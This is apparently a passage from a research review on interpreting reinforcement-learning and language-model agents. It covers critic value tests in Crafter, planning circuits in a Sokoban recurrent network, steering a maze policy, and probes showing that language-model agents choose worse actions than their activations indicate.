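The critic's values were high at the start of an episode and dropped to near zero as the agent collected items. Adding wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe to the inventory in an early state also generally lowered the critic's value for that state, even though these items are useful.

Each achievement gives a reward only once. The agent's input doesn't list its past achievements, but the inventory reveals many of them. An agent with a stone pickaxe must already have collected wood, placed a table, made a wood pickaxe, collected stone and made the stone pickaxe. It can't earn those five rewards again, so an accurate value estimate should fall. Naderi and colleagues call this a heuristic, and it can fail when the agent has used up its materials.

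Discounting also contributes. In one example episode, the agent had nearly all the achievements by step 300 and found a diamond at step 610. With γ = 0.99, a guaranteed reward of 1 that is 310 steps away is worth only about 0.04.

The same effect makes some expected orderings unreliable. Naderi and colleagues report that the critic typically gives visible stone a lower value when the agent has a wood pickaxe than when it doesn't, although the agent needs the pickaxe to collect stone. They treat this as a limitation of the method. The critic's ranking may well be correct, because an agent without the pickaxe can still earn rewards for making it and for collecting its first stone. Running the agent from each edited state and measuring its return would test this.

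### Why most episodes ended in lava

The agent ended 69.0% of its episodes by walking into lava. The share was 78.0% when it had collected a diamond and 64.2% when it had not. Naderi and colleagues explain that in Craftax-Classic, lava ends the episode without a penalty, while an agent that dies from hunger, thirst or combat receives a penalty of 0.1 for every health point it loses. Starving from full health reduces its reward by up to 0.9. Losing a health point and regaining it later also slightly reduces the total reward, because the gain is discounted.

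Once few rewards remain, dying in lava can therefore bring the highest return. Just before the agent entered lava, its food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2% of cases, and the critic's value was negative in 71.8%. Naderi and colleagues describe such states as "depressed", but the way the rewards add up is enough to explain the behaviour.

A PPO agent doesn't consult the critic when acting, so the critic affects its behavior through training. Entering lava gives no reward and has no next state, so the one-step error r + γV(s′) − V(s) reduces to −V(s). If V(s) is −0.2, the error is +0.2, and PPO makes the move into lava more likely.

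The missing penalty may be specific to this version of the game. Hafner describes falling into lava as one of the ways health reaches 0, and each lost health point lowers the reward by 0.1, which implies a penalty of 0.9 for falling in at full health. *Craftax* does not list lava among its differences from Crafter.

Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of −2 for any death. In the example above, entering lava would give an error of −1.8 instead of +0.2. The agent stopped walking into lava and did significantly better at the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a plant. Both take a long time, so an agent that stays alive has more chances at them. The size of the gain is uncertain because there was only one training run of each kind and the learning-rate schedules differed. The new agent's learning rate fell to zero over its 10 billion steps, whereas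 the original checkpoint came a tenth of the way through a longer schedule.

### Does the critic contain a world model?

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic has an implicit world model, meaning that it has learned the dynamics of its environment, rather than only associating diamonds with reward. But a critic could also learn which combinations of features precede reward without learning what each action does.

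Such a critic would pass all six tests. In every state of the diamond test, the agent was facing a diamond with the right pickaxe and about to mine it. A table of the average return that followed each combination of diamond and pickaxe would rank the four versions correctly without containing any information about how actions change the map. A thirsty agent near water also tends to earn more reward afterwards than a thirsty agent far from it. A critic fitted to returns learns this kind of regularity. The success rates rose during training as the agent began to collect each item, which is consistent with both explanations.

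Even perfect values do not always determine the environment's dynamics. In the 2 × 2 grid discussed earlier, "up" and "right" from the bottom left cell both lead to cells worth 1. If the two actions swapped destinations, every value would stay the same. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) examines when this ambiguity disappears. In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, the action values for a single goal determine the dynamics for almost every reward function. With random transitions, the paper's general guarantee requires at least as many goals as states.

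They also extracted the environment's dynamics from trained agents by holding the action values fixed and adjusting a model of them until the Bellman equation held as closely as possible. For a simulated robot arm trained to reach four positions, the resulting model was highly accurate. Policies trained entirely inside it could bring the arm to a target velocity almost optimally, although the original agent had been trained only to reach positions.

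This is good evidence that value functions can contain a world model, but it doesn't extend to the Crafter critic. Letcher and colleagues' method needs action values, usually for several goals, and a fully observed environment. The Crafter critic gives only state values for one reward function, and the agent sees only part of the map. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that agents competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, but this result doesn't cover a critic trained on one reward either.

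The answer depends partly on what counts as a world model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a weaker definition, which requires a network to represent the world's state but not what actions do. To rule out trivial cases, a function as simple as the one that reads the state from the activations must not be able to read it from the network's input or output, and changing the representation should change what the network does. Crafter's input lists the blocks and inventory, so finding those in the activations would not count. Whether the agent can mine a diamond right now is a better candidate, but one step before the reward, this can largely be read from the critic's output. Naderi and colleagues tested only the output, whereas researchers looking for plans in policy networks have probed the activations.

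A harder test would keep the same combination of features and change only what the agent can reach. For example, a diamond could be five steps away, with an open path to it in one version and lava blocking the way in the other. Naderi and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers only diamonds within immediate reach.

### Do the edited states resemble those in training?

Naderi and colleagues edited the game's own description of the state, so every tile and item remained valid. This is a clear advantage over blurring pixels, but an edited state can still combine valid parts in an unusual way. For example, an agent deep in a cave with the inventory of an early state may lack the pickaxe it would have needed to dig its way in.

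The critic's unfamiliarity with edited states could inflate some of the results. In the diamond, iron and plant tests, the unedited version should always rank highest, so a critic that gave lower values to any unusual state would pass all three, whatever it had learned about pickaxes. The inventory test is less vulnerable to this problem because putting an early inventory into a late state should raise the value. The water test is also less vulnerable because it sets health and water to fixed levels in all the versions it compares.

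Two controls would help. Researchers could edit something irrelevant, such as a distant tree, and check that the value barely changes. They could also start from states in which the agent sees a diamond but has no iron pickaxe, then add the pickaxe; the edited version should rank highest. Researchers can also restrict edits to realistic combinations. *From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) describes an attribution method that does this by replacing hidden features only with values that occur alongside the visible ones when the agent plays.

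## Do policy networks plan, and which internal signals cause an action?

A PPO agent chooses its actions using only its policy, whatever its critic has learned about the environment. The policy network might react to features of the current screen, or it might first compute a sequence of future moves. Researchers distinguish between these possibilities by reading the network's activations and then changing them.

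### What a probe can show

To train a probe, researchers record a network's activations in many states and label each state with the quantity the probe should predict. They then test the probe on new states.

A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain certain information, but the network may not use it to choose actions. Suppose two activations, a and b, both equal 1 when the goal is on the left and 0 when it is on the right, and the policy head depends only on b. A probe trained on a identifies the goal's side perfectly. When the goal is on the left, setting a to 0 changes the probe's prediction to right, but the agent still goes left because b hasn't changed.

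A probe can also succeed by computing a feature that the network has not computed. For example, it may detect a wall from activations that merely copy the screen. Researchers therefore keep probes small and train the same kind of probe on the raw observation as a baseline. Only an improvement over this baseline counts as evidence that the network computed something.

The choice of test states also affects probe results. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) probed recurrent PPO agents on tasks with a hidden state. With data from the agents' own behaviour, linear probes did not decode the hidden state well in 106 tasks, and a more flexible probe did well in only three of those. With data from random play, linear probes did poorly in ten more tasks. They had scored well on those ten before only because the agents visited some states much more often than others.

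### What an intervention adds

An intervention can show whether the network uses the information. There are three common kinds, each with its own control:

- Steering adds a vector to the activations, often the probe's own weights. The control is a random vector of the same size.
- Ablation removes the information in some activations, for example by setting them to zero. The control is to ablate the same number of other activations.
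- Patching copies activations from another run. The control is to copy them from a run in which the quantity of interest is the same, which should change nothing.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) describes the patching control as part of a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which checks that behaviour stays the same as long as the quantity supposed to cause it stays the same.

Interventions can also mislead. A large edit can break the network, and an edit may fail only because the network holds the same information elsewhere, as it did for buzzsaws in CoinRun. An edit just before the output will almost always change the action, but this reveals little about how the network chose it.

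### Planning or a learned reaction?

Every trained policy is a fixed function from what the agent has observed to an action, so in one sense it only reacts. Whether it also plans depends on how the network computes the action. An agent might avoid pushing a box into a corner because such pushes went badly in training, or because the network predicts that the box could then never reach its target.

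In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that a planning agent must form plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. A probe can provide evidence that the plans exist, and an intervention can test whether they influence the agent's actions. Evaluation is the hardest of the three to establish. The best evidence for it would be that a problem several steps ahead changes the agent's current choice, in situations too varied for a memorised rule to cover.

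### A Sokoban agent that forms plans

Bush and colleagues studied Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. They trained the agent for 250 million steps without a model of the environment.

The network is a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent design from 2019. Each of its three layers has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. A convolution updates each square's memory from that square and its neighbours. Before each move, the network makes three passes, called ticks, through all three layers.

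For each square of the board, the probes predicted two things:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never"
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Each probe's input was the 32 activations for one square in one layer, so it had only 160 weights. It did far better than a baseline probe given the same square of the raw observation. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input barely helped the first probe, although it greatly improved the baseline. The network therefore stores its predictions about a square in the activations for that square.

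Across the whole board, the predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grow over several ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several grow at once. In some levels, the network first forms a direct route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. When the researchers added a wall during an episode, the plan changed in some cases to go around it. When they removed a wall, the network sometimes failed to find the new shortcut.

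Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the plan became a steadily better prediction of what the agent later did.

A set of hand-made levels tests whether distant consequences affect the first move. The agent starts next to a box that it can push straight onto a target, but doing so blocks a corridor with another box and target at its far end. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra time when the corridor was two squares long, two steps of waiting when it was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14. In the longest corridors, the probes showed the plan extending backward from the far end, and the first move changed once the plan reached the entrance.

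This is close to the test proposed above for the Crafter critic, where the objects stay the same and only what the agent can reach changes. A fixed rule such as "push a box onto a neighbouring target" would fail at every corridor length. But convolutions pass information mainly between neighbouring squares, so any computation that depended on the far end of the corridor could take longer when the corridor is longer. The result shows that the network looks ahead, but not that it compares complete plans.

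### Can researchers change the plan?

To test whether the plans cause behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the unedited agent takes, and a long one. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route until the agent or box had passed that square.

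In the Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent must walk to the boxes by either a short or a long route. In the Box-Shortcut levels, it must push a box along one of two such routes. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. Each type had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals.

| Edited layer | Agent-Shortcut, probe's vectors | Agent-Shortcut, random vectors | Box-Shortcut, probe's vectors | Box-Shortcut, random vectors |
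|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between sets. In these levels, disturbing the short route may sometimes be enough to send the agent the other way. The edits to the third layer are the most convincing because they outperformed random edits by the largest margin. After successful edits, the probes also showed a new plan along the long route, including squares the researchers had not edited.

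### Which readable signals does the network use?

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar DRC on difficult standard levels instead of hand-made ones. They also controlled the size of each edit. Bush and colleagues add the probe's weights p to the activations h whatever the probe's current score, which is h·p. Taufeeque and colleagues make the smallest change that raises the score to a chosen level α:

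h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

For example, if h = (1, 0) and p = (3, 4), the score is 3. Adding p once raises the score to 28. To reach α = 53, the formula adds p twice. If the score were already above 53, the formula would leave h unchanged.

The table shows how well each probe predicts its quantity and how often editing that quantity changed the action as intended. An F1 score of 100% means the probe found every case with no false alarms. In the best case, an edit counts as a success if at least one of the possible alternatives worked, such as any of the other three directions for a box.

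| Quantity | Prediction (F1) | Effect of edits, average | Effect of edits, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent's moves | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts about as well as the probe for the agent's moves, but editing the agent's internal representation of either one rarely changes the action. The probes' accuracy alone would have suggested that both were part of the agent's decision.

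The low figure for the agent's moves seems to contradict the success of the Agent-Shortcut edits. Later work by the same group suggests this may be because the signals for the agent's own path matter only when it isn't pushing a box. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent is walking towards the boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues also edited only the current square, so the rest of the plan still conflicted with the edit.

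The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Most circles begin in the first five steps, when the agent's plan is worse than usual. During a circle, the plan's F1 score rises by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 at matching times in other episodes. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced each circle with an equally long wait, the agent then made the same moves as it had after circling for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The circles therefore seem mainly to give the agent more time to compute.

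### How the Sokoban network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went beyond probes and worked out much of the network's algorithm from its weights. The network's three layers have 96 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. The researchers labelled 59 of these as path channels. Most path channels represent one direction of movement, and a high activation at a square means the agent or a box will move in that direction from there.

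The network builds a route as follows.

1. Filters detect boxes, targets and the agent, and activate a few squares around them in the path channels.
2. Other weights extend each route by one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Weaker weights start a turn, so routes go straight where they can.
3. Walls produce negative activations, which stop the route. These spread back along it and weaken it, so that an alternative can take over.
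4. Where two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.
5. A further group of channels picks out the step at the agent's current square and passes it to the output.

The weights in the second step encode which square each move leads to, so they contain part of a model of the environment. Separate long-term channels store moves for later, for example when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions.

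Several interventions support this account. Erasing the path channels' memory of earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing it in a random set of 37 path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference. To test the third step, the researchers made the negative activations positive where a route was about to weaken. This preserved the route in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones.

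They also edited single actions, as in the earlier study:

| What the researchers edited | Share of edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box-movement probe (2024) | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent-movement probe (2024) | 20.7% |

The first figure is the highest but the least informative about planning, because those channels directly determine the output. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes relied partly on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The evidence supports this clearly for the agent's moves but only weakly for the boxes, where the margins of error overlap.

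The account also led to a successful prediction. The network was trained on boards of 10 × 10 squares including the outer walls, and on much larger boards its routes fade before they connect. Strengthening the recurrent weights by a factor of 1.2 should sustain them. With this change, the network solved zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares, compared with 15 × 15 before. (A small readout replaced the final layers, which accept only the original size.)

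### Does the network search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They had found no sign that the network held competing plans at the same time, and a probe for the value of a plan had failed.

The 2025 analysis changes part of this answer by showing that the network does represent alternative routes and choose between them. In a level with two equally good routes, the representations of both were active at first, and the slightly stronger one then suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both representations stayed active.

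The network usually chooses short routes because they connect first, not because it compares expected rewards. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a shorter route is worth more, but the strength of a route's activations does not reflect its length. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two partly drawn routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7. The network chose the longer route when both were two squares short of the target, but the shorter one when the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two.

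Of the studies covered here, the Sokoban work provides the strongest evidence of planning. The network represents future moves, these representations influence its actions, and an obstacle ahead can make it drop a route before the agent takes it. Its evaluation is crude, since it checks whether a route works and otherwise favours the one it finishes first. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Whether that label fits depends on how much evaluation one requires of a mesa-optimiser.

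### Redirecting a maze agent

An earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), edited the agent's target instead of its plan. The agent was trained with PPO to reach a piece of cheese in ProcGen mazes, and its network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. A later section covers what the agent does when the cheese is elsewhere.

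About halfway through the network, one layer has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations. The researchers identified by eye 11 channels that were active at the location of the cheese. They then replaced these channels' activations with those from other mazes and checked the most probable action at the junction where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. Across 200 mazes, this action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, but they also carry other information.

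Mini and colleagues then set a single activation, out of 32,768 in that layer, to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured this control as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct action along the path to each square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this mean was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, the chance of walking a ten-step path without deviating is about 3%, although an agent that strays can return. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. Control was weaker for squares far from the route to the top right corner.

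Mini and colleagues showed that an internal signal for the location of the cheese, the agent's goal, causes actions, but they did not show that the network plans. To reach a distant square, the agent must choose its turns according to the walls, and the study did not look for a representation of those turns. The network could have stored a route, or it could have worked out each step from the cheese's location and the nearby layout.

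### Decoding the future in ForageWorld

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for planning in ForageWorld, a larger and less predictable environment. It is a modified version of Craftax in which the agent must find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. The arena has 96 × 96 squares, and the agent sees only 9 × 11 of them at a time. Each agent had a recurrent network of 512 units and was trained with PPO.

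The agents first explored in widening loops, then returned to known food patches by direct routes. They preferred patches where they had eaten less and met fewer predators. From the network's current state, a linear probe could decode an agent's position relative to its starting point up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. The probe was more accurate than a baseline based on average displacement.

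Decoding an agent's past positions from the network's state is good evidence of memory, but decoding its future positions is weaker evidence of planning, because those depend on its present position and its habits. If an agent far from its starting point usually turns back, a probe can predict its later position from its current one, even if the network has not computed a route. A stricter baseline would predict future positions from the agent's true position, heading and recent path. Simmons-Edler and colleagues read the network's state without editing it, so the decoded positions may not influence the agent's choices.

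The signal also depended on an additional training objective, which taught the network to output its current position. When the network was trained on reward alone, the probe did no better than chance. The agent also performed worse in large arenas, but not in small ones, which suggests that knowing its position helps it. But removing the objective affects everything the network learns, so it is a much less precise test than editing the position signal in a trained agent.

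### Separate modules for each direction

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained networks to be easier to separate into modules. They assigned each neuron a position and penalised weights more heavily when the neurons they connected were further apart. The algorithm also occasionally swapped neurons' positions to shorten the strongest connections. The policy networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The agents had to reach a goal among moving obstacles, or the correct one of two keys, in 4 × 4 or 3 × 3 × 2 grids.

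With a strong enough penalty, the networks split into one module for each axis of movement. The researchers tested a module's role by setting all its weights to −50, which effectively disabled it. This reduced forward and backward moves by 83% in one network, and up and down moves by 95% in another. With a weaker penalty, the modules were less separate. Disabling one reduced moves along its axis by 91%, but disabling the other reduced moves along its own axis by only 42%.

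Reversing the sign of a module's weights did more damage than disabling the module, because the agent then moved the wrong way. In one key-finding network, up and down moves normally led to 37 successes for every failure. The ratio fell to 9 to 1 when the module was disabled and to 1 to 103 when the signs of its weights were reversed.

These interventions identify causes of actions, but the task doesn't require planning. The network receives the position of every object relative to the agent, so a simple reaction such as "if the goal is to the right, move right" solves most of the task. The modules appeared because the penalty encouraged them, so networks trained without it may not contain any. The penalty also reduced the average return by about 12% in the two obstacle tasks and 0.8% in the key task at the point where modules emerged.

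### How far do these results extend?

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and extension weights in four more DRC networks trained from different random starting points, so the Sokoban findings don't depend on a single training run. They also probed a non-recurrent network, whose activations predicted box pushes with an F1 score of 84.5%. In that network, the plan improved from layer to layer instead of from tick to tick. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a non-recurrent network, and in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man.

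Other features of the setting make plans unusually easy to form and to find. The DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, so researchers know where to look for the plan for each square. The rules are deterministic, the whole board is visible, and boxes and targets provide obvious places to start a route from either end. Yet even in this network of only 1.29 million parameters, 21 of the 96 channels have no clear meaning. Moving an obstacle slightly can also change which route the network chooses, and the circuit does not explain why. A robot or a ForageWorld agent that sees only part of its surroundings could solve its task quite differently.

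The methods used to study planning in policy networks apply to more kinds of models than the findings do. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probing and activation patching on language models that write rhyming couplets. Probes found information about upcoming words in the hidden states. To test which of this information the models used, the researchers replaced the hidden state at one position with the hidden state from a run with a different rhyme, then checked whether the second line ended in that rhyme. The position that controlled the rhyme shifted from the last word of the first line to the line break after it. Value probes in language models, covered in the next section, need the same kind of test.

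## Why do language-model agents choose worse actions than their hidden states indicate?

A language model that acts in an environment is a policy. Its state is the text so far, including instructions, observations and its own earlier actions. An action, such as clicking on a product, can take several tokens, and multiplying the tokens' probabilities gives the action's probability. The reward, such as 1 for a correct answer, often arrives only at the end.

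Values for such a policy can come from a critic or a probe. A critic is trained alongside the policy and, for language models, is usually a second copy of the model with a new output layer. A probe estimates values from the activations of a trained model. Nobody trained the model to supply those values, and its actions may not depend on them.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that such probes often ranked the better action first while the model chose a worse one. *Represented but Not Used*, their paper, calls this mismatch value–policy dissociation.

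### Two tasks and their target values

Luo and colleagues studied three open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, without training them on the tasks.

In Grid, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 board with obstacles. It sees only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists everything it has found so far. The 7B model reached the goal in 12.6% of episodes, GPT-OSS-20B in 54.6% and the 32B model in 58.1%. The agents often alternated between the same two actions, and the 7B model did so at least once in 81% of its episodes.

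The researchers trained a linear probe on 1,200 maps to predict the values of all four moves from the activations at the last prompt token. The target value of a move is the negative of the length of the shortest route from the next cell to the goal, treating unexplored cells as free. A wrong move onto a free cell therefore adds exactly two steps to the route on the known map.

In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent has 15 steps to find and buy a product that fits an instruction. It earns a reward between 0 and 1 based on how well the purchase fits. No formula gives the value of a click, so Luo and colleagues let the model continue 40 times from each candidate click and averaged the final rewards. They trained a linear probe to predict which of two products had the higher average reward, using the difference between the activations at the two product codes in the prompt. The probe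 did not cover search queries.

The WebShop target estimates the Q-value of an action under the model's own policy, while the Grid target is the action's Q-value if the agent takes the shortest route after it.

Each probe had a simple baseline. In Grid, it was the Manhattan distance to the goal, which ignores obstacles. In WebShop, it was TF-IDF, a score for how many distinctive words a product shares with the instruction.

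### How often the probe and the policy disagree

The table shows how often the policy and the probe picked the better action:

| Task and model | Both right | Only policy right | Only probe right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 39.6% | 1.8% | 58.3% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 0.1% | 37.5% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 64.0% | 0.2% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 40.4% | 8.3% | 43.9% | 7.4% |
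| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 12.7% | 39.8% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 40.4% | 9.5% | 39.8% | 10.3% |

In Grid, the probe identified the best move from the model's activations in at least about 98% of states. It was almost always right even when the model chose a different move, so the "only probe right" column nearly equals the policy's error rate.

In WebShop, the probe was right in 80–84% of cases and the policy in 49–55%, about the same as choosing between two products at random. But Luo and colleagues kept only pages on which the model's sampled clicks varied, so the comparison covers only choices on which the model was already inconsistent. An average over 40 continuations also has a standard error of up to 0.08, so some of the "worse" products may have been just as good. The table shows how many errors were made but not how much reward was lost.

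### Did the model compute the values, or did the probe?

The probe learned from correct answers, so it might compute the values itself. The Grid prompt lists every known obstacle, and another linear probe recovered the whole known map without error in 72–80% of states. The model might therefore represent the map without evaluating its moves.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can miss its goal while acting sensibly on a mistaken map of the board. It therefore judged GPT-OSS-20B's moves against a map decoded from the model's activations. In Luo and colleagues' Grid, the decoded maps were mostly correct, so mistaken maps cannot explain most of the errors.

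The best evidence that the model computes values is that the probe ranked moves correctly even where an obstacle blocked the direct route and Manhattan distance gave the wrong order. Another linear probe recovered the distance to the goal from every cell, including those that required a detour. A weighted sum of separate map features cannot capture an obstacle's effect, because that effect depends on where the agent and the goal are.

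However, the activations contain thousands of numbers, and a linear probe could compute the values from some that combine map features for other reasons. The values became easier to read in the middle layers, but that may only be because information about the map reaches the last token there.

Training the same probe on the raw map and on the activations of an untrained network with the same architecture would test this directly, but Luo and colleagues report neither baseline. In WebShop, the probe might detect how well a product fits the instruction without any prediction of what happens after the click. TF-IDF rules out only the simplest kind of fit, word overlap.

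*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) answers a related objection, that a probe may capture only part of what the model uses. Without intervening on the model, it compares the payoff the model achieves with the payoff it could have achieved by acting on the decoded belief. Similarly, the table above shows that better choices could be decoded from the activations, but not whether the model or the probe did the last part of the computation.

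### Why pushing along the probe's direction did little

The direction in a model's activations that best predicts a value may not be the one that changes the model's choice. Suppose v is how much better action A is than action B, and n measures a habit that also affects the choice, such as repeating an earlier move. One activation equals v + n and another equals n. The policy picks A if their sum, v + 2n, is above zero. A probe can recover v exactly by subtracting the second activation from the first. But moving the activations along the probe's direction raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, so the sum and the choice stay the same.

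With v = 1 and n = −1, the activations are 0 and −1. The probe correctly favours A, but the policy picks B because the activations sum to −1. The smallest edit that raises the probe's reading by 2 adds 1 to the first activation and subtracts 1 from the second. The sum stays at −1, so the policy still picks B. A rise of 2 in v would instead add 2 to the first activation and leave the second unchanged. Editing the activations to copy that change raises the sum to 1, and the policy switches to A.

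Luo and colleagues' method, natural value transport (NVT), learns such natural changes from pairs of examples. In Grid, each pair consists of two prompts that differ only in whether one cell is free or blocked. In WebShop, it consists of two products on the same page. If Δh is the difference in activations and Δv the difference in value, NVT fits a matrix B that minimises

Σ ‖Δh − BΔv‖² + a penalty on large weights in B

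To steer the model, the researchers choose a change in value that favours the action the probe prefers, multiply it by B and add the result to the activations. They then measure how much the log-probability of that action rises relative to that of the alternative.

Edits along the probe's direction had almost no effect in any layer when they were scaled to produce the desired change in the probe's output. When they were as large as NVT's edits, they worked in some layers, so size explains part of the difference between the two methods. NVT had a more consistent effect, mostly in late layers. Neither random edits of the same size nor a shuffled version of NVT reproduced this pattern.

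The direction of the edit therefore matters, but it is still unclear what the edit represents. The paired Grid prompts differ in their maps as well as their values, so NVT may work partly by making the model behave as if a cell were blocked.

### Does steering improve whole episodes?

Luo and colleagues then used the probe to pick an action at each decision and NVT to push the model towards it. The outcome is the success rate in Grid and the average reward in WebShop:

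| Task and model | Outcome without steering | Outcome with steering | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 0.140 | 0.300 | 24.2% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.580 | 0.640 | 16.9% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 0.590 | 0.680 | 37.3% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 0.473 | 0.501 | 42.3% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.417 | 0.458 | 16.5% |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 0.358 | 0.452 | 55.1% |

The WebShop gain for the 32B model, from 0.358 to 0.452, is the most convincing. It comes from 454 episodes, and breaking loops cannot explain it because only 2% of the unsteered episodes contained a loop. The Grid results are less certain because they cover 100 maps per model and the controller replaced moves into known obstacles or off the board with the highest-scored valid move. The 7B model looped in 85% of its unsteered episodes, so random edits might also have helped it, but the comparison of outcomes had no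 random-edit control.

### What else could drive the choice?

Models also fail to act on conclusions they have written down, which can be measured without a probe. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's Gemma 2 models on tasks where each of several buttons gives a random reward and the agent must try enough of them to find the best one. The models' written reasoning was correct in 87% of cases, but in 64% of those they still pressed the button that had given the best rewards so far. With ten buttons and 50 steps, even the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, tried only about 65% of the buttons.

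The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, also tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in its prompt, even when that action led to low rewards. When the prompt repeated an action many times, this model copied it 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest model. Similar copying could cause the loops in Grid and WebShop, although Luo and colleagues did not test this. Schmied and colleagues attribute the copying to pretraining on text. When they trained the models with reinforcement learning on their own reasoning, the models explored more and acted on their reasoning more often.

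Reasoning before acting may help for a similar reason. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that agents' actions became more consistent with the available information after reasoning, and that more precise estimates of the state did not fully explain the improvement. Luo and colleagues did not ask for reasoning in their prompts. They required a one-line answer in the Grid prompt and ran GPT-OSS-20B at its lowest reasoning setting. The rates they measured may therefore be lower in agents that reason at length, and they may also be lower in models much stronger than the three tested.

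### Value signals in other models

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, found a similar signal in π0.5, a model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. They trained a linear probe on activations from successful runs to predict the fraction of the task remaining. This fraction resembles a discounted value, which also depends on the distance to the goal. A monitor flags a run as failing when the probe's estimate falls too far behind the usual schedule. It scored 0.79 in simulation and 0.78 on real robots, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The activations helped to reveal failures that the policy did not correct.

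Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for the units that carry such signals. They trained a probe to predict whether a model would answer correctly, then kept only the inputs with the largest weights. Fewer than 1% of the units in a layer predicted success about as well as the full set. In a 7B model, they then set the top 1% of these "value neurons" to zero in one layer at a time. Accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers tested. Removing random units left it at 74.6%.

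The drop shows that the model depends on these neurons, but not that it depends on them for their value information. Xu and colleagues warn that they may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations, and removing those could disrupt many computations. Removing the value neurons barely affected the recall of facts, but errors have less chance to build up in a short factual answer than in a long solution.

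### Why some training methods dropped the critic

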